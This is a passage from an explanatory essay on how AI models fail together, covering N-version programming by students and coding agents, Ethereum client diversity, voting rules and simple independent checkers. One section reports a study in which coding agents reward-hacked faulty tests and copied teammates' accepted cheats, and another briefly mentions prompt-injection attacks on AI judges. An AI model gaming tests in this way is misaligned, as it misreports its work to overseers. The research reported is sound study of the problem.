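The same distinction helps with decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job. Some researchers fear a monoculture, in which every model decides alike and a person rejected by one is rejected by all. Others fear that equally accurate models will disagree so often that whether a person gets a job depends on which model the employer happened to buy.

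*Monoculture or Multiplicity*, a 2025 paper, tested both ideas with 50 models, six prediction tasks and four variations of the prompt. The models' predictions were clearly similar, but people were rarely rejected by every model. Even a single model's predictions varied somewhat when the prompt changed.

These findings are compatible. Someone assessed by 50 models has 50 chances to be accepted, so rejection by all of them can be rare even when the models are strongly correlated. Someone who can apply to only three employers has fewer chances and is more likely to be rejected by all of them.

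### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks are becoming less useful for studying joint failure because improved models fail fewer questions. After the audit, Chen's best model had failed only about four mathematics problems, which leaves little data on common weaknesses. Tests with many apparent failures offer more data but need the most checking. Even with no joint failures in 330 questions, the true rate could be as high as 0.9%. Kohli's panel is also partly out of date because it includes GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which their makers have since replaced.

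Most of these tests ask for a label, an option or a number, but people usually want more than that. Manrique and colleagues tested models on free-text questions about Colombian law. No model scored above 0.45 out of 1 for factual correctness, and only about half of the laws and rulings the models cited were correct. They did not measure how often several models gave the same wrong advice. Kohli cautions that correlations may differ for open-ended writing or code review.

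Long agent tasks are even harder to cover in tests. If a model makes an unrecoverable mistake on 1% of steps, it will fail about 40% of 50-step tasks. Two such models with independent failures would both fail on 0.01% of single steps but on about 16% of whole tasks, so a low joint failure rate on short questions doesn't rule out a high one in use. Comparing the models is also harder, because once two agents take different first steps, they no longer face the same inputs, and a tester has to compare whole attempts from the same starting point. Each attempt is expensive, so these tests tend to be small.

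None of these benchmarks measures how models behave under attack. One common attack is prompt injection, which hides instructions in text that a model will read. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), committees of models have made AI judges more resistant to such attacks. To measure the protection in a particular product, a tester has to attack all the models together and adapt the attacks to the whole committee, because an attack designed for one model shows only whether the others happen to resist it.

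## When AI models write code to a fixed specification

AI models most resemble Ethereum's client teams when they write code to a fixed specification, because the code's output can be checked against a reference program. In the 1980s, two researchers counted joint failures in such code written by human programmers, and in 2026 two groups did the same for code written by AI models.

### The Knight–Leveson experiment

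In N-version programming, several teams separately write versions of a program to one specification. A system runs all the versions on each input and uses the majority's output. Supporters expected that separately written versions would rarely fail on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

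Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote Pascal programs from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given size, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for every program so that they wouldn't filter out the same faults from all of them. The 27 finished programs then ran on one million random inputs. The outputs of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, were used as the correct answers. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

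Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed on two of those. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

Programs written by students at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia failed on 2,297 inputs and one from California on 936. They had 325 failures in common, while chance alone would give them about two.

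Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and other programmers overlooked one of these cases. That oversight caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. They didn't blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct.

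#### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students objected that Knight and Leveson had measured casual student work, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had never tested their own programs for independence. A NASA-led team had tested 20 programs from four universities for independence and reached the same conclusion as Knight and Leveson.

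The reply also gives failure rates that partly support both sides. A single program failed on about 700 inputs per million on average, and a vote of three programs failed on about 40. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates imply that a vote would have failed on about one input per million. Voting therefore cut the failure rate by a factor of about 17, but the rate was still about 40 times what the multiplication rule predicts. Knight and Leveson claimed only that nobody should rely on the method for extreme reliability, not that it was useless.

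### Repeating the experiment with coding agents

Writing several versions of a program used to cost several times as much as writing one, which mostly confined the method to safety-critical systems. AI has made extra versions cheap. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents, which combine a language model with a tool that lets it edit files and run programs. They used five tools, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), and generated one program from the original specification with each of the 69 combinations.

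Of the 69 combinations, 48 produced a program that passed 200 random tests. Twelve didn't deliver the required program, five delivered one that crashed, and four delivered one that gave a wrong answer. The 48 programs that passed then ran on a million inputs, and 27 never failed.

At least two programs failed on each of 429 inputs, compared with 115 inputs expected if failures were independent. That is 3.7 times the expected number, compared with about ten times for the students' programs. This comparison makes the AI programs look more independent than they were, because one very poor program failed on 10,469 inputs and so raised the number of joint failures expected by chance. Without that program, the expected number falls to about 31, while the observed number is still 429.

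The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. Two other programs shared the remaining 10 joint failures. The group of 18 included programs in all three languages and from several tools, so the differences in language and tool provided diversity mostly in name only.

#### The circumcircle mistake

Most of the failures came from two conditions that depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The programs should have found the smallest circle that contains all three points, called the minimum enclosing circle, but many computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three. The two circles differ when the points form a triangle with an angle of more than 90 degrees.

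The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5 centered halfway between the first two, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the condition allows a radius of 8, the points fit, but a program that mistakenly uses the circumcircle will report that they don't.

Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explains a smaller group of failures well, where the specification did not say which of two equivalent angles to compare and rounding made the choice matter. It fits the circumcircle mistake less well, because whether three points fit inside a circle has a definite answer.

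The 200 acceptance tests had little chance of exposing the mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million will pass 200 random tests 92% of the time.

#### Where voting helped

Ron and colleagues also took a majority vote in each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. The mean number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for majority votes. Sixty-eight percent of the groups had no failures, compared with 56% of single programs.

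The median number of failures was zero for both single programs and groups, because more than half of each had none. The improvement was in the worst cases. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs, while the worst group failed on 419. A breakdown of the averages, calculated from the published counts, shows which failures voting removed.

| Inputs | Failures per million, average single program | Failures per million, average vote of three |
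|---|---|---|
| Only one program fails | 230 | 0 |
| The 419 inputs that 18 programs fail | 157 | 131 |
| The 10 inputs that two programs fail | 0.4 | 0.03 |
| All inputs | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed every failure unique to one program, but only about a sixth of the failures from the shared mistake. About four-fifths of the total improvement came from outvoting the single worst program. Without that program, voting lowers the mean only from 173 to 123. Another 1,000 random tests would almost certainly have exposed the worst program, using far fewer resources than running three programs forever.

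The researchers conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful engineering strategy. That is fair for someone who has several programs and no good way to tell which is bad, but voting may not be better than spending the same effort on testing. None of the 11 admitted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have done as well as the best groups, though nobody could have known that in advance.

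The experiment covers only one specification, which has been public for 40 years, so some models may have trained on solutions to it. Each combination also produced only one program, and another run would probably give different counts.

### A broader test with 224 problems

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write Python, C++, Java, C and Rust programs for 224 programming-contest problems. They used three styles of prompt, with five attempts at each combination. The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and an average of about 21 edge cases, such as the largest input allowed.

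They measured how much of the possible benefit a vote delivered:

share of gain realized = (reliability of the vote − average reliability of its programs) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of its programs)

Reliability here means the chance of passing every test for a problem. For example, if the programs average 88% reliability and voting raises this to 91%, but would raise it to 95% if the programs failed independently, then voting achieves 3/7, or 0.43, of the possible gain.

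| Programs in the vote | Share of gain realized, three programs | Share of gain realized, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All groups | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| All from the same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| From different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| In different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| All from the same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| From different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

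Voting achieved less than half of the gain that independent programs would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model wrote every version. Changing the model helped much more than changing the language or the prompt. Going from three programs to five made almost no difference to the share of the gain achieved, although average reliability rose from 0.90 to 0.91, compared with 0.88 for a single program.

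Part of the shortfall probably comes from some tests being harder than others. The formula assumes that a program is equally likely to fail any of the tests for a problem, but programs in general are more likely to fail edge cases. Difficulty doesn't easily explain why groups of programs from one model did so much worse than mixed groups, since both drew on the same set of problems.

The choice of models also mattered. Votes that combined GPT-OSS with Gemini 2.0 Flash achieved 0.59 of the possible gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. For one pair of small models, a vote of five was less reliable than its average member. The most reliable pair, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. Nogueira and colleagues therefore advise testing the best single model before paying for several.

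Programs that fail on different inputs can still contain the same mistake. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, which asks how values on a grid are connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of these programs made the same mistake of using overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Counting only joint failures would make the programs look more diverse than they are.

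The twelve models were mostly small or already dated, so current models would fail less often. But contest problems are short and precisely specified. The researchers argue that this is close to a best case for independence, and that larger, vaguer projects would probably show less of it.

### What a specification adds

A specification lets people detect and repair errors, but it doesn't make the errors independent. This distinction is easy to miss on Ethereum. In these experiments, the coding agents all had the same precise specification, and more than a third of the admitted programs still failed on the same inputs.

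Programmers can repair these faults as they would a bug in an Ethereum client, and Knight and Leveson corrected all 45 in their students' programs. A company can make the same kind of repair if it has a model write a program and then runs the program, but not if it asks the model for each answer directly.

A specification also makes comparison more useful than voting. In 5,406 of the groups of three, at least two programs failed on the 419 shared inputs, so the vote failed. But in 85% of those groups, the third program gave the right answer, which a voting system in operation would have discarded. A developer who compared the outputs before release would have seen the disagreement, and the reference program would have shown which answer was right.

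### AI-written blockchain clients in 2026

AI can now write much of a blockchain client cheaply, but the 2026 examples are experiments and don't measure how often such clients fail together.

One developer built ETH2030, an Ethereum client, with Anthropic's Claude Code in about eight days, for roughly $7,100 in model fees. According to Ecosyste.ms' *ETH2030* (2026), it passes all 36,126 of the Ethereum Foundation's state tests, which check the results of executing transactions. But it executes transactions using code imported from Geth, so it inherits any bugs in that code. Counting ETH2030 as a separate client would therefore overstate a network's diversity.

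The developer's announcement, which Bankless quotes, said the client "Syncs with mainnet", but the project page described much less progress. On the main network, the client had set up the first block and started looking for other machines. On a test network, it had downloaded about a third of the chain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, called the experiment impressive but said the client "almost certainly" had critical bugs.

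*RosettaBitcoin* (Guyot, 2026) describes a project with more separate code, in which one developer used coding agents to build twelve programs that check Bitcoin blocks, each in a different language. All twelve passed 45 shared tests and validated the first 5,000 blocks of a test network, and nine continued past block 100,000. None had gone from an empty start to the newest block, and none was a complete Bitcoin node.

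When one of the programs failed on a real block, the developer could turn the failure into a test for the others. For example, a transaction in block 56,447 listed malformed public keys among those that could sign for a payment. The correct behavior is to treat a malformed key as a non-matching key and continue. Sharing such lessons makes every program more accurate, but a wrong lesson would spread just as easily. Guyot warns against treating the twelve programs as independent, since they share a developer, tests and some libraries.

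### Client teams that use the same coding models

Ethereum's client teams could keep separate code and still lose some independence if they all used the same model to write it. To see how a shared mistake would affect a network, suppose five clients, each with a fifth of the stake, are drawn at random from the 48 programs in the 2026 experiment and receive one of the 419 inputs that expose the shared mistake.

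| Clients that make the mistake | Chance | Result on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 37% | The others finalize the correct result |
| Two or three | 57% | Neither side has two-thirds of the stake, so finality stops |
| Four or five | 6% | The network finalizes the wrong result |

Real client teams test their software far more thoroughly than this, so the percentages are not a forecast. They show why comparing clients before release is better than relying on the network's vote afterwards. All five clients would share the mistake in only 0.5% of such draws. In every other draw where the mistake was present, comparing the clients on 10,000 random inputs would have a 98% chance of revealing it.

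Random inputs are less likely to expose rare faults in a protocol as complicated as Ethereum. Jeong and colleagues found that the official consensus tests exercised only 46.3% of the conditions that decide whether a block is valid. They counted a condition only if one test met it and another broke it. A coding agent that works until every official test passes gets incomplete feedback on the other conditions. Tests that the researchers generated raised the figure to 91.1%. Tests that check only whether a client accepts a block would also miss some of the faults they found, because the clients accepted the block and then computed different ledger states.

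The Ethereum Foundation compares execution clients every night. Shastry's *Trust No Single Witness* describes a case from July 2025 in which a client's new cryptographic code accepted invalid points on a curve. The comparison flagged the problem about 12 hours after the change, and the team merged a fix two days later. But the comparison can't detect an error if every client misreads a rule in the same way.

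Shastry's remedy is to have a language model write tests from the text of each protocol change, so that a client can fail even when all the clients agree. If the same model also wrote the clients, it may misread the text the same way both times. Knight and Leveson likewise noted that a person who writes the tests is likely to make the same common errors as the programmers. It is therefore safer to have a different model or a person write the tests.

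Coding models can also help find faults that clients share. The Ethereum Foundation's *triage is the product* (2026) describes AI agents that found a bug in a networking library used by consensus clients. The bug would have let an attacker crash those clients remotely. The team spent far less effort finding candidate bugs than working out which were real. Kamba and Sannai expect that searching every client for a fault found in one will become more important as coding agents spread.

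Client teams could also record which model wrote each piece of code that affects consensus. Anyone measuring Ethereum's diversity could then count the share of stake that depends on each coding model, as well as on each client. If most of the stake depended on one model's version of a new rule, some of the teams could have another model write that part again and compare the two versions. The results of Nogueira and colleagues suggest that this would help more than asking the same model again in another language or with a different prompt.

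## Voting, comparison and independent checks

The number of wrong answers that reach users depends on both how often a system's components fail together and how the system combines them. Failover runs the second model only when the first doesn't answer, so it can't catch a wrong answer. To catch wrong answers, a system has to run several components on the same request, then take a vote, compare the answers or have one component check another's work.

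### Comparing two models

Models A and B from the earlier example fail on 10% and 8% of questions, and both fail on 4%. On multiple-choice questions, they gave the same wrong answer in 70% of their joint failures. Suppose they now answer in free text, and the figure is 60%. A system that answers only when the two agree would have these results on 1,000 questions:

- On 860 questions, both models are right, and so is the system.
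- On 24, both give the same wrong answer, and the system passes it on.
- On 116, the answers differ. B is right on 60 of these, A on 40 and neither on 16.

Comparison therefore lets through a wrong answer on 2.4% of questions and refers another 11.6% elsewhere, for example to a person. B alone would be wrong on 8%.

The benefit depends on having a better way to settle the 116 disagreements. If the system always chooses B's answer, running A wastes money. If a person settles them and is right 95% of the time, about six more wrong answers get through, bringing the total error rate to 3.0%.

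The system gives 56 fewer wrong answers than B alone but makes 116 referrals. If referrals always produce the right answer, the system is worthwhile when a referral costs less than about half as much as a wrong answer. That is probably true for insurance claims but probably not for film recommendations.

### Majority votes and stricter rules

With three or more models, a system can usually answer without help, because two of them may agree even when the third doesn't. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, gives a formula for how often a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer:

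chance that all M models give the same wrong answer = sᴹ × E[p(x)ᴹ]

As before, p(x) is the chance of failure on question x, and E is the average over questions. Each question has one tempting wrong answer, and s is the chance that a model that fails will choose it. The table is for models that resemble A and B, with an average error rate of 9%, a phi of 0.39 and an s of 0.77. At that value of s, when two models both fail, they both choose the tempting answer 60% of the time.

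| Rule | Right answer | Wrong answer | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 92.0% | 8.0% | 0% |
| Two models must agree | 86.0% | 2.4% | 11.6% |
| Two of three must agree | 92.8% | 5.0% | 2.2% |
| All three must agree | 82.6% | 1.1% | 16.3% |
| All four must agree | 80.0% | 0.6% | 19.4% |

The majority vote of three is right only slightly more often than B. It gives fewer wrong answers mainly because it gives no answer when all three models disagree. Requiring four models to agree cuts wrong answers to 0.6%, but the rate would be about 0.002% if the models failed independently.

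Liu also tested voting with Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5. Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions to each problem, and Liu used the four models' separate answers to choose one. On olympiad mathematics, the chosen solution was right 72.6% of the time, compared with 65.4% for a vote among Qwen's own 12 solutions. On graduate-level science questions, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points and could be due to chance.

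All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of MMLU-Pro questions, 3.0% of the science questions and none of the AIME competition problems. Four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all match only about once in 700 times, far less often than the 14.3% that Liu attributes to the limited number of options. The panel was also right on only 46% of MMLU-Pro, surprisingly low for these models, so some of the apparent shared errors may come from grading faults or truncated answers, as in Chen's first release.

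#### How many votes to require

A stricter voting rule can leave most questions unanswered. Tieman and Markou scored groups of five models on ten benchmarks. In a typical group, requiring three matching answers gave 71.6 right and 12.7 wrong answers per 100 questions. Requiring all five to match cut wrong answers to 1.9 but left 70 questions unanswered.

For decisions to approve or reject something, Li and Hai choose the number of votes from the costs of the two possible mistakes. They use this ratio:

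κ = (share of bad cases × cost of accepting one) / (share of good cases × cost of rejecting one)

Suppose 10% of proposed code changes are bad, and accepting a bad one is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one. Then κ is (0.1 × 20)/(0.9 × 1), or about 2.2, and a simple majority may be too lenient. The best number of approvals to require also depends on the reviewers' accuracy, but it never falls as κ rises.

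Li and Hai tested this on committees drawn from their 28 models, using half of the cases to choose the rule and the other half to measure losses. Their method reduced losses by 15.7% compared with a simple majority. About four-fifths of that reduction came from choosing the threshold by cost while assuming that errors were independent, and the rest came from allowing for correlation. A buyer can therefore get most of the benefit without estimating correlations.

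Correlation between reviewers reduces the protection a unanimous vote gives. If three reviewers each approve 20% of bad changes and their errors are independent, all three approve a bad change 0.8% of the time. At a latent correlation of 0.6, about the average for open-weight models from different families, that rises to about 6.4%.

### Weighted votes

A weighted vote gives more influence to more accurate members. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the best weights for questions with two possible answers:

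weight = ln(accuracy / (1 − accuracy))

Suppose one model is right 97% of the time and three others are each right 80% of the time. The strong model has a weight of 3.48, and each weaker model has a weight of 1.39. Two of the weaker models can't outvote the strong one, because their weights total 2.77, but all three can, because their weights total 4.16.

This formula assumes independent errors. If the three weaker models are nearly identical, their agreement provides little more evidence than one vote, and the system will overrule the strong model when it shouldn't. If all members are equally accurate, their weights are equal, and *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves that a plain majority is the best rule under its assumptions.

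Weighting the votes of Kohli's nine judges did little to improve the panel's score. On one set of sentence pairs, weighting by accuracy raised the score from 72.0% to 72.2%, while a method that estimates each judge's reliability without an answer key lowered it to 70.7%. Weights based on the judges' correlations closed about a fifth of the gap to independent voting on one test but did worse than a plain majority on another. These weights are hard to estimate accurately because nine judges have 36 pairwise correlations. On three of the four tests, the best single judge beat every combination of judges.

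*Agreement Overstates Evidence* uses correlations more cautiously, to decide which AI-labeled examples to keep for training. Its method, CorrFilter, ranks an example lower when the judges that agree on it tend to make the same errors.

### When two answers count as the same

All these rules need a way to tell whether answers match, which is easy for multiple-choice letters but hard for paragraphs. GenLayer, a blockchain whose programs can call language models and read web pages, has had to write rules for deciding when answers match. According to GenLayer, each validator runs its own model, such as GPT, LLaMA or Claude, and the network picks five validators at random for each transaction.

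One machine, the leader, carries out the task and proposes a result. The validators then check it, usually by doing the task themselves and comparing results. If a majority accepts the result, others have a limited time to appeal before it becomes final, according to GenLayer. If a majority rejects it, another leader tries. If the validators never agree, the transaction changes nothing.

The programmer decides what counts as a match. GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* describes several options:

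| Output | When a validator accepts the leader's result |
|---|---|
| Structured data | The text is identical once both machines have put the fields in the same order |
| A match result with an explanation | The score and the winner are the same, whatever the explanations |
| A price | The two prices are within 2% |
| A quality score from 0 to 10 | The scores are within one point, but a zero matches only another zero |
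| A longer analysis | A language model compares both versions and finds that they meet a stated rule, such as having the same outcome |
| A summary | The validator's model reads the source and finds the leader's summary accurate, without writing its own |

GenLayer warns programmers against having validators check only the format of the leader's output. If a validator confirms only that the verdict is one of three permitted words and that the confidence score is between 0 and 100, the leader is still deciding alone, because nobody has checked whether the verdict is correct.

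The guide includes no measurements of how often these rules accept a wrong result. Under the scoring rule, the outcome can depend on which machine leads. If five machines would score a text 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, a proposal of 7 is within one point of three of these scores, but a proposal of 5 is within one point of only two. The rule for summaries loses the protection of a second answer, because the validator's model sees the leader's work before it produces its judgment.

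Using a language model to compare answers adds another component that can fail. Suppose the comparison misses 5% of real differences between A and B and wrongly reports a difference in 5% of matching answers, and the system gives B's answer whenever it finds a match. Wrong answers rise only from 2.4% to about 2.6%, but referrals rise from 11.6% to 15.4% because many matching answers are flagged as different. A designer can often avoid this by asking each model for a short decision field as well as an explanation and comparing only the decisions.

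#### Having a judge choose

For a poem or a business plan, no two answers will match, so a system might have a judge pick the best one or have a model combine them. *When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared these methods on 42 tasks, including coding, fiction and policy analysis. Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each wrote an answer. Judges compared the system's final output with an answer from Claude Opus alone, so a score of 50% means the extra models made no difference.

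| Method | Original judges | Separate judges |
|---|---|---|
| A panel of other models picks one answer | 81% | 61% |
| The three writers vote for an answer | 50% | 51% |
| Another model blends the answers | 18% | 31% |
| The panel picks among three answers from Claude Opus | 51% | 50% |

The original judges had also picked the winning answers, so their scores partly measure agreement with their own choices. With separate judges, the panel's lead over the other methods shrank by between 53% and 67%. Picking an answer still scored highest and blending answers still scored lowest, though the experiment included only one round of blending by one model.

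The quality of the judge limits how much such a system can gain. Exactly one of A and B is right on 100 of the 1,000 questions, and B is right on 60 of those. The judge therefore has to pick the right answer on more than 60 of them to do better than B alone. If it chose at random, it would get about 50 right, and the system would do worse than B alone.

### Choosing the members

The best choice of models depends on the rule. For a judge or router, at least one model should be right on each question. For a vote, weak models that make the same mistakes can outvote a better one. For comparison, matching wrong answers do the most harm, but unnecessary disagreements also cost money. In an earlier example, the buyer replaced B with a less correlated model that failed on 12% of questions, and the joint failure rate stayed at 4.0%. If matching errors also stayed at 60% of joint failures, comparison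 would let through as many wrong answers as before but refer 15.6% of questions instead of 11.6%.

A model's provider is a poor guide to which other models will complement it. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Of the panels it tested, those that mixed leading commercial judges with open-weight ones provided the most independent information and had the highest majority-vote accuracy.

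#### A measure based on compression

Buyers can also choose members with the compression measure that Tieman and Markou calculated from 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts. For two answers x and y to the same prompt, it starts from this distance:

distance = (C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y))

C is the compressed size, and xy is the two answers joined together. If two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and 800 bytes together, the distance is (800 − 400)/500, or 0.8.

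This distance also depends on how long the answers are and which characters they use. To remove those effects, the researchers shuffled the bytes of each answer 20 times and measured the distances again. For each prompt, they fitted a line that predicted the real distances from the shuffled ones across all 703 pairs of models. Each pair's score is the part of the real distance that this line didn't predict, averaged over the 100 prompts. A high score means two models arrange their text more differently than length and characters alone would predict.

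The average rank correlation between this score and shared wrong answers was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The effect is modest, equivalent to about 5% of the variation in ranks, but the correlation was negative on all ten families of benchmarks after the researchers accounted for accuracy and for how similar the answers were in meaning. It shrank to −0.128 and −0.106 with two better measures of meaning, and was weaker with common compression programs such as gzip.

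The researchers then scored all 501,942 possible groups of five models and selected the 200 most diverse. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for groups of similar accuracy. They also gave slightly more right answers, 72.4 compared with 71.6. When at least four models had to agree, the diverse groups answered fewer questions and were no more accurate on those they answered.

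Compressing text takes very little compute and needs no answer key, so even a small improvement may be worthwhile. But the tests covered one set of models and questions with definite answers. They don't show whether the score would help with agents or with models released later.

#### Adding a weaker model

Maryanskyy and colleagues report that a team did better with a weaker member. When Claude Haiku replaced GPT-5.4, the panel's picks scored 73% with the separate judges, up from 61%. The researchers suggest that a weaker answer makes the best one easier to recognize. However, the swap both added Haiku and removed GPT-5.4, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The researchers had not planned this comparison and treat it as exploratory.

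### Why models should answer before seeing each other's work

Even well-chosen models can lose their independence if they see each other's answers. Vaid tested this with AI coding agents in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026). Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each programming problem included a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The agents had instructions not to tailor code to the tests and to report a problem if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by returning the answer the test expected.

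The study involved 17 preregistered experiments and 20,111 agents, most of which used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which a program had labeled accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Suppose three agents vote on each task, and each cheats 7% of the time. If they cheat independently, at least two of them cheat on 1.4% of tasks. If the second agent sees the first one's accepted cheat and copies it 94% of the time, at least two cheat on at least 6.6% of tasks, which makes the vote barely better than a single agent.

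Rejecting the cheat gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw the cheat in the record still cheated (59 of 172). Copying fell from 96% to 68% when agents saw a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. Vaid suggests that agents may copy because the "accepted" label acts as permission, because the record shows them a method that works, or both.

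Cheating also spread without labels. In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code of six neighbors, and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none cheated.

Warnings worked best before a cheat had been accepted. When the record had no labels, an honest agent's chat message about the faulty test cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18. After the cheat had been accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

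The choice of model also made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The experiments show that the same model can behave very differently when it can see other agents' work, which testing each agent alone would miss. The percentages don't measure how often agents copy ordinary mistakes, because most of the experiments began with a planted cheat and every task had a faulty test.

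A system can collect every model's answer before showing any model the others' answers. If the models then discuss the question, the system can keep the first answers and record which models changed theirs, so that a consensus reached through discussion doesn't look like several separate judgments. Reviewers can likewise write down their verdicts before reading earlier reviews. A team that measures joint failure should let the models see as much of each other's work in the test as they will in the product.

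### Checkers of a different kind

A system can have one model produce an answer and another component check it, instead of asking several models for answers. The check is weakest when a model judges its own work. In Liu's experiment, Qwen also scored its own 12 solutions. The highest-scoring solution was right less often than a simple vote among the 12 on five of the seven benchmarks, and about as often on the other two.

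Taking a majority vote over several runs of a poor checker can make its results worse. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) examined models that check the steps of mathematical solutions. GPT-OSS 20B's score on one measure fell from 76% to 32% when a majority of several verdicts from the model replaced a single verdict. Voting made the model's usual mistake more consistent. Voting was more useful after further training had improved the checker.

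In the two-model example, checking A's answers against B's catches 76 of A's 100 errors and raises a false alarm on 40 of A's 900 right answers. If a set of ordinary tests catches 90 of those errors and raises fewer false alarms, it is a better checker than B and almost certainly cheaper to run. The tests may also miss different errors than a model would, because they work differently.

#### When the second component may have no faults

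Another advantage of a very simple checker is that it may contain no relevant faults. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) shows how much this helps. The work grew out of the assessment of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One ran about 100,000 lines of software, while the other was much simpler and used none.

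Call the complex component A and the simple one B. The bound is:

P(both fail) ≤ P(A fails) × P(B has any fault)

B can fail only if it has a fault, and for the bound we assume the worst case, that a faulty B fails every time A does. Whether B has a fault is fixed by its design and doesn't change with the input, so A's failure on a particular input is no evidence about whether B has a fault. We can therefore multiply the probability that A fails by the probability that B has a fault.

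If A fails on 1 in 1,000 inputs and there is a 1% chance that B has any fault, the probability that both fail on a randomly chosen input is at most 1 in 100,000. This holds even if some inputs are much harder than others, although such variation makes it invalid to multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- Either component can make the system safe by itself, for instance by shutting down a reactor or withholding an answer.
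- "Fault" means anything that could cause the dangerous failure in question. B may have other defects.
- The inputs used to estimate A's failure rate are representative of real use.
- The evidence for B comes from its simplicity and from proof or thorough analysis, as well as testing. If B fails even once in the final tests, the claim is lost.
- The estimate must allow separately for causes that could defeat both components, such as a mistake in the safety requirements.

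Littlewood and Rushby handle the last point by adding a term for shared causes. They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value, which raises the total in the example to about 2 in 100,000. If A's failure rate and the chance of a fault in B were both 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be about 1 in 100,000. Improving either component beyond a certain point therefore hardly lowers the total unless the engineers can also rule out shared causes.

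A checker can work as designed and still cause harm if its rule is wrong. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines Airbus was designed to treat any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as bad data. When the aircraft stalled and really did roll that fast, the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover.

#### Why a second large model doesn't qualify

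The bound gives no benefit when the checker is a large language model, because nobody can plausibly claim that it has no relevant faults. In the running example, B failed on 80 of 1,000 questions, so the chance that it has a fault is 100%. The bound is then 10% × 100% = 10%, which is A's own failure rate.

The formula uses the chance that B ever fails, not B's 8% failure rate. Multiplying the two failure rates would give 0.8%, but the actual joint failure rate is 4%. For two complex components, engineers have to add the covariance from Littlewood and Miller's formula, here 3.2%, to the product of the failure rates. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, likewise limits the simple product to special cases in which one component is simple enough that it might be perfect.

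A large model can still be component A. Component B could be the program from the melatonin example that checks a dose against a pharmacist's limit, and it would be able to block the reply. Engineers could examine every line of that program and credibly claim that it has no faults. The claim would cover only excessive doses and would depend on the pharmacist's limit being right.

The input to the program has to be simple too. If a second language model must find the dose in a paragraph of advice, that model becomes part of the checker, and the claim no longer holds. The first model could put the dose in a separate field, but it might write a different number in the text. It is safer for the program to check the number in the field and insert it into a fixed sentence, so that the user sees only the checked dose.

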